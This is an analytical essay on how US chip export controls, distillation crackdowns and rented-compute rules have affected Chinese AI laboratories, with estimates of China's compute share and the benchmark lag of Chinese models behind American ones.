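The agencies cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. This shows that the companies wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models. The agencies say that distillation brought "significantly shorter" development times and lower costs, but give no figures for either. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) likewise notes that the disclosures don't quantify the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector. Much of the evidence is presumably in the American companies' records, which outsiders can't check.

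The accused companies have said little. In February, Liu (2026) reported in CNN's *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* that DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's allegations and that CNN had asked all three companies named by Anthropic for comment. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* reports that the Chinese government rejected the American claims and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI.

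Others object that American AI companies are themselves widely accused of training on other people's data without permission, as Computer Weekly points out. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't excuse false identities or stolen credit cards, which would be fraud whatever one thinks of training on another model's answers.

Anthropic argues that the campaigns support the case for chip controls, because distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. Training the student model does take chips, but distillation also weakens the controls by letting a laboratory get more out of the chips it has. In the earlier example, a ban left a laboratory with 40 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had. If distillation helped as much as a 50 percent increase in compute, the laboratory would in effect have 60 percent, and its delay would fall from about 7 months to 4 (at fivefold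 growth a year). The 50 percent is an assumption, because nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation helps these companies.

The three agencies advise American companies to watch for unusual accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could make stolen data less useful, but honest customers who fell under suspicion would also get worse answers and might never find out why.

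### Switching to an open model

Users can switch to an open-weight model without deceiving anyone. There is little direct evidence of how many have switched because of a restriction. The June order ended too soon to drive many customers away, and customers in China couldn't officially buy Claude in the first place, so neither case produced many departures to count.

Open models are also hard to track once published. NTIA notes that developers who release a model's weights can no longer see how people use them. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one company might download a model fifty times for tests and never deploy it, while another downloads it once and serves a million customers.

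Singh reports that Chinese open-weight models have become popular in the United States, especially with small and medium-sized businesses. These businesses could have bought American models but mostly chose Chinese ones because they were cheap. They would have done so without any restriction, so their choice shouldn't count as a response to one. It does show that customers elsewhere who are blocked from American models could switch to Chinese ones.

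Whether an open model is good enough depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose a closed model costs 4 cents per task and gets 3 percent of tasks wrong, while an open one costs half a cent and gets 5 percent wrong. The open model saves 3.5 cents per task but makes two more mistakes per hundred tasks, so it is the better choice if a mistake costs less than $1.75 (3.5 cents divided by 0.02). A shop sorting customer emails would choose the open model, but a bank checking loan contracts probably wouldn't. Restricting the best closed models therefore hurts most where small differences in quality are worth a lot. The open Kimi K2.7 was already good enough for some of the security work that worried officials in June, if Anthropic's tests were sound.

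### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported in August that the Trump administration was considering whether to include open-weight models in its voluntary pre-release review scheme, which exempted them at the time. Reviewing a model before release makes more sense for open models than closed ones, because a developer can't withdraw an open model after releasing it. But Chinese companies have no obvious reason to submit their models to the US government before release, so a voluntary review would mainly affect American developers of open models.

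Washington has also discussed restrictions on Chinese models since Moonshot launched Kimi K3. A source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that American lawmakers could make it illegal to download and deploy such models, according to Singh. A ban wouldn't remove the files from the internet, and a person running a model on a private computer would be very hard to catch, but a business with auditors and large customers would probably obey. The law would reduce Chinese developers' influence in the United States and hurt the small companies that use Chinese models to save money. It would have no direct effect on what Chinese developers can train or on their users in other countries.

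Nvidia has signed open letters against restricting open-weight models. It has a commercial reason to do so, since American businesses that run Chinese models still need chips.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. An American company can download Kimi, train it further and sell it under another name. The January 2025 rule addressed a similar problem by keeping a closed model built on open weights exempt if the additional training took no more than 10^25 calculations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher. A ban on Chinese models could set a similar limit, but inspectors would need the company's training records to apply it. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, makes it even harder to decide which models are Chinese. The American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate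 early training data for its own model, Inkling. If the ban counted such models as Chinese, it could cover Inkling too.

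## How far Chinese AI has been slowed

At the end of 2025 Chinese companies had roughly a seventh of the world's AI compute, and in 2026 their best public models were about six to eight months behind the best American ones. The restrictions caused only part of each gap. American companies also have far more money, and Chinese models might have lagged even without controls.

### China's share of the world's compute

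ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents adds up four kinds of chips:

| Where the compute came from | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The largest figure is also the least certain. ChinaTalk derived it from known overseas projects, mainly a cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, and then scaled it up to allow for undiscovered data centres. The range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, comes from adding the four low ends and the four high ends. If the errors are independent, the range narrows to roughly 2.2 to 4 million, because all four estimates are unlikely to be too low at once.

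A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two writers didn't compare numbers until they had finished. But the second writer admits to a lot of "vibes-based guessing" and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's compute. That implies a total of 2 million without rented chips, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million on the same basis. Most of the difference is due to ChinaTalk's lower smuggling figure. But the totals were bound to be similar, because ChinaTalk took its numbers for legal imports and Huawei chips from Epoch AI. A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article cites a more independent figure, from a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops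 at the end of 2025. An H100 does about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers and two with 8-bit numbers, so this means either 1.6 million H100s or 800,000, depending on which the official meant.

ChinaTalk compares its total for China with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, which gives China a 14 percent share. Epoch AI also estimates that Google alone has around 5 million, and that OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025, more than four times what it had a year earlier.

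80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a much larger gap, with the United States having roughly 16 times China's computing power. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, attributes the same number to the Institute for Progress but describes it as an advantage in training compute, which is a different quantity because companies also use chips to serve customers. Leaving out rented chips also raises the ratio, from six to about ten.

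### Months behind

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to reach the best American score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months. Every model that led the index in that period was American.

Epoch AI found a lag of only four months for January to May 2026, but it compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. OpenAI and Google have also published open models, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. The lag of Chinese models behind American ones was probably similar in that period, because Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max.

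The four-month figure also depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open model's actual score must be higher, the average lag is six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about as much as OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart.

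The US government's estimate is longer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. CAISI has a stake in the result because it belongs to the department that writes the chip controls, but its estimate is within the range of the others.

Chinese models may do better on tests their developers have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that the open ones lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. American companies also keep some of their strongest models from the public, so the true lag is longer than the measured one. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours still expected China to need months to match Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model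 from April.

Results for hacking ability vary more. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. That month the institute and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). To convert this gap into months, we would need to know when American models last scored 32 percent.

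Percentages can also make the gap look tiny. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the best Chinese model was 3 percent behind on the LiveBench tests in September, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The Chinese model scored 81.1 and the American model 83.4, so the Chinese model lost 14 percent more points (18.9 against 16.6). Heffernan cites a gap of 2.7 percent on Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Arena ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage gap between them is meaningless. On the usual rating formula, the 39-point difference means people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

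Rankings change within weeks. Kimi K3 was third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was fourth and only 3 points behind the leader, according to 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026). A month later it trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 18 points, 47 to 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. American companies had released better models in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its method, so the two gaps aren't comparable.

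Tom's Hardware also cites a more recent Epoch AI estimate, which puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware itself suggests the lag could grow to nine months.

### Late releases and scarce chips

A laboratory can keep up on benchmarks and still lack chips for its next model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Business Times, provides the most specific evidence of this, though its sources are unnamed people familiar with the companies.

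Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but missed the date. The model was to have roughly 3 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). One source blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation, and said the new restrictions on rented chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models three or four times that size.

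Moonshot is more exposed because it rents most of its training compute and prefers providers abroad. It has released a major model every six months, and it expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. Under the delay formula, with compute growing fivefold a year, an extra six months corresponds to losing about 55 percent of a company's compute.

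Moonshot has already scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information, cited by Reuters. It has since looked for chips to rent in Europe, although the November rule covers data centres there too. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in Asia now have spare capacity. If so, the rule stopped some rentals within days, and operators outside China and the United States bore some of the cost.

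Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. Their forecasts could also be too gloomy, since a company hoping for a licence benefits from stressing the harm. But the high price of H200 servers in mainland China and Huawei's admission that it couldn't meet demand at home both support the claim that chips are scarce. The Reuters report describes no limits on existing users, so it is better evidence of delayed training than of rationed service.

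### Did scarcity make Chinese laboratories efficient?

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that came to $5.6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions on a model. The figure excluded earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek saved compute by using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token, doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and compressing what the model stores about earlier text.

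Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek's savings as evidence that laboratories adapt to a chip shortage instead of being held back by it. However, DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, which calculated about as fast as the H100 and only had slower connections to other chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until October 2023. V3 is therefore partly an example of a badly drawn rule.

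Developers everywhere were also learning to do more with less. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute next to its index scores:

| Model | Released | Training compute (10^24 calculations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 | 146 |
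| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 | 141 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

Whitfill and colleagues estimated that better algorithms make compute 3.5 times as effective each year. At that rate, a laboratory in December 2024 should have been able to match GPT-4 with about a ninth of its compute. DeepSeek used about a sixth and scored 7 points higher than GPT-4. It was probably ahead of the trend, but other laboratories could also have made much of the same saving.

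OpenAI, which had plenty of chips, achieved a similar reduction in compute with gpt-oss-120b, which used less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scored 15 points higher. Qwen3-235B used about as much compute as gpt-oss-120b and scored 5 points higher, but their scores' uncertainty ranges overlap. Compute efficiency also differs greatly among American laboratories. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, although Epoch AI calls both compute figures speculative.

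Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 five months later with less than a tenth of the compute. General progress in algorithms over five months would explain a saving of about 40 percent, but the actual saving was more than 90 percent. Moonshot may have found better methods, but the table leaves out the compute that went into any other model whose answers Kimi learned from, so this kind of training, called distillation, would make Kimi look more efficient than it is.

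DeepSeek's recent work on memory is better evidence that scarcity influenced research. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek says its V4.1 Flash needs only a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory as the previous generation to keep track of the text so far. Chinese chipmakers lack this kind of memory. But it is expensive for everyone, so DeepSeek would have had a reason to save it even without the controls.

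### What the formula predicts

The delay formula can also estimate how far a country with less compute should lag behind, if we replace the share of compute a laboratory has left with the ratio between the two countries' compute. The middle column below assumes that only compute matters and that it grows fivefold a year. The last column adds the 3.5-fold yearly gain from algorithms and assumes that Chinese laboratories learn new methods as soon as American ones do.

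| American advantage | Lag from compute alone | Lag with shared algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 13 months | 8 months |
| 10-fold | 17 months | 10 months |
| 16-fold | 21 months | 12 months |

The Institute for Progress did a similar analysis using Epoch AI's index, according to Heffernan. It estimated that a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead was about six and a half months, and the institute concluded that distillation had closed roughly half the gap.

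That conclusion depends heavily on the ratio. With a sixfold advantage and shared algorithms, the formula predicts a lag of eight months without any distillation, close to what CAISI measured. With a 16-fold advantage, the predicted and measured lags differ by several months, which distillation or something else would have to explain. The institute's figure for training compute is more relevant for judging models, but the companies don't publish how they divide their chips between training and serving customers.

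Even if the ratio is right, the estimate attributes to distillation whatever compute doesn't explain, which would include the effects of talented staff, stolen secrets and errors in the compute figures. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the word "drafting" instead, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Chinese laboratories read American research, adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, and buy similar training data at lower prices. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States in any of these ways.

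These lags differ from the delay that the controls caused, which depends on how much compute China would have had without them. According to McGuire, China accounted for 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If it would otherwise have had the same share of the world's compute, its actual 14 percent is 56 to 70 percent of what it would have had. At fivefold annual growth, the delay would be about three to four months, or about two if Chinese laboratories kept up with new algorithms.

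On these assumptions, the controls caused between a quarter and a half of China's lag of seven or eight months. Evasion and workarounds greatly reduced their effect. Without the smuggled and rented chips, China's share of the world's compute would fall to about 7 percent, and the delay from compute alone would rise to between eight and ten months. The 20 to 25 percent figure is the weakest part of this calculation, because nobody knows how much Chinese companies would have bought during the AI boom without the controls.

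### Stockpiles, talent and money

ChinaTalk counts about 198,000 Nvidia A100s that China bought from 2020 to 2022, before the first rule, but they now provide only 2 percent of its compute. Another 5 percent comes from the H800 and the weaker A800, which Nvidia sold in the year before the rule covered them. Those two chips mattered much more in 2024, when DeepSeek trained V3. The H20 and a similar AMD chip add about 9 percent. That share understates their value for running models, because the H20 has unusually fast memory for its computing speed.

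Smuggled and rented chips make up about half of the total. Trade statistics suggest that smuggling is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. It is less clear how useful rented chips are for training. According to ChinaTalk, the delay in sending data to distant data centres probably rules out large training runs. A reader objected that distance shouldn't matter much and that Chinese limits on exporting user data are the bigger obstacle. Moonshot's reported reliance on foreign data centres for training suggests that the reader is right about distance.

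China also has skilled researchers who could narrow the lag regardless of how many chips it has. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, and more of them now stay there. If talent is why the lag is only seven months, the chip controls may be slowing Chinese AI more than the short lag suggests.

A sceptic could argue that China has less compute simply because its companies spend less. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, 80,000 Hours reports. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that five American companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, and four big Chinese companies about $102 billion. The American companies would therefore invest about 7.5 times as much, which is close to the sixfold gap in compute.

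But the companies might spend more if they could buy the chips they want. The weaker Nvidia cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered had a total list price of about a third of that $102 billion. Chinese buyers also pay far above the world price for restricted chips, which they would have no reason to do if money were the only limit. Chip supply therefore seems to limit the biggest companies, while some start-ups might run short of money even in an open market.

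We can't tell how much the controls slowed Chinese AI by comparing its lag before and after them, because Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first rule. Difference-in-differences doesn't help much either, because only the United States has a comparable AI industry, and the controls may have affected American companies too.

### Did the controls fail, or did the US fail to enforce them?

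Chatham House argues that controls on chips alone will largely fail to slow China, because smuggling is widespread and developers can improve models without more computing power. It also argues that countries benefit from AI by using it, which doesn't always require the best model. The Business Times wrote that China's gains raise questions about how useful the controls are. Chatham House accepts, however, that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. It wants broader controls, including checks on who uses powerful models and rented chips.

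80,000 Hours argues that China keeps up only with American help, including American chips. If that is true, the good Chinese models of 2025 and 2026 are evidence of poor enforcement, and the controls would work if the US government closed the remaining routes to that help. But this argument can explain any result, because its supporters can credit the controls for a weak Chinese model and blame smuggling for a strong one. Critics of the controls have the same problem if they treat every Chinese success as proof that the controls failed and every delay as temporary.

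The November 2026 rule makes both arguments easier to test because it restricts rented chips, the largest source of Chinese compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips and couldn't replace them, they would lose 36 percent of their compute. That would add two to three months to the lag under the formula. Supporters of stricter enforcement should therefore expect a lag of eight to eleven months by late 2027, with Moonshot and Z.ai releasing their flagship models later. They should expect a shorter lag if BIS grants many licences.

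The gap in compute should also widen as American companies add chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship more compute in 2026 than existed in the world at the end of 2025. Even if no other company sold anything, China would need about 3.2 million more H100-equivalents to keep its 14 percent share. Huawei is likely to supply fewer than a million. If the controls work mainly by limiting compute, their effect should grow in 2027 even without further rules.

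If the critics are right, the lag should stay at about six months or shrink, and Chinese laboratories should release leading models trained entirely on Chinese chips. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls performance on domestic chips the real benchmark. He expects the gap to widen at first but thinks switching to domestic chips could make China less vulnerable later. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

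Whether smaller updates or new flagship models are delayed first may show which restriction caused the delays. Chan expects the safeguards against distillation to slow smaller updates first, because developers use other models' answers mostly in the later stages of training. Limits on rented chips should delay flagships more, because they need long initial training. If Z.ai and Moonshot keep publishing good updates in 2027 but their flagships arrive late, a lack of chips is the more likely cause.

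The lag could also shrink without any progress in China. If American companies hold back new models for six more months of safety tests, the best public American model will be older, and Chinese models will look closer to the frontier. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese laboratories would also wait six months longer for new models to learn from.
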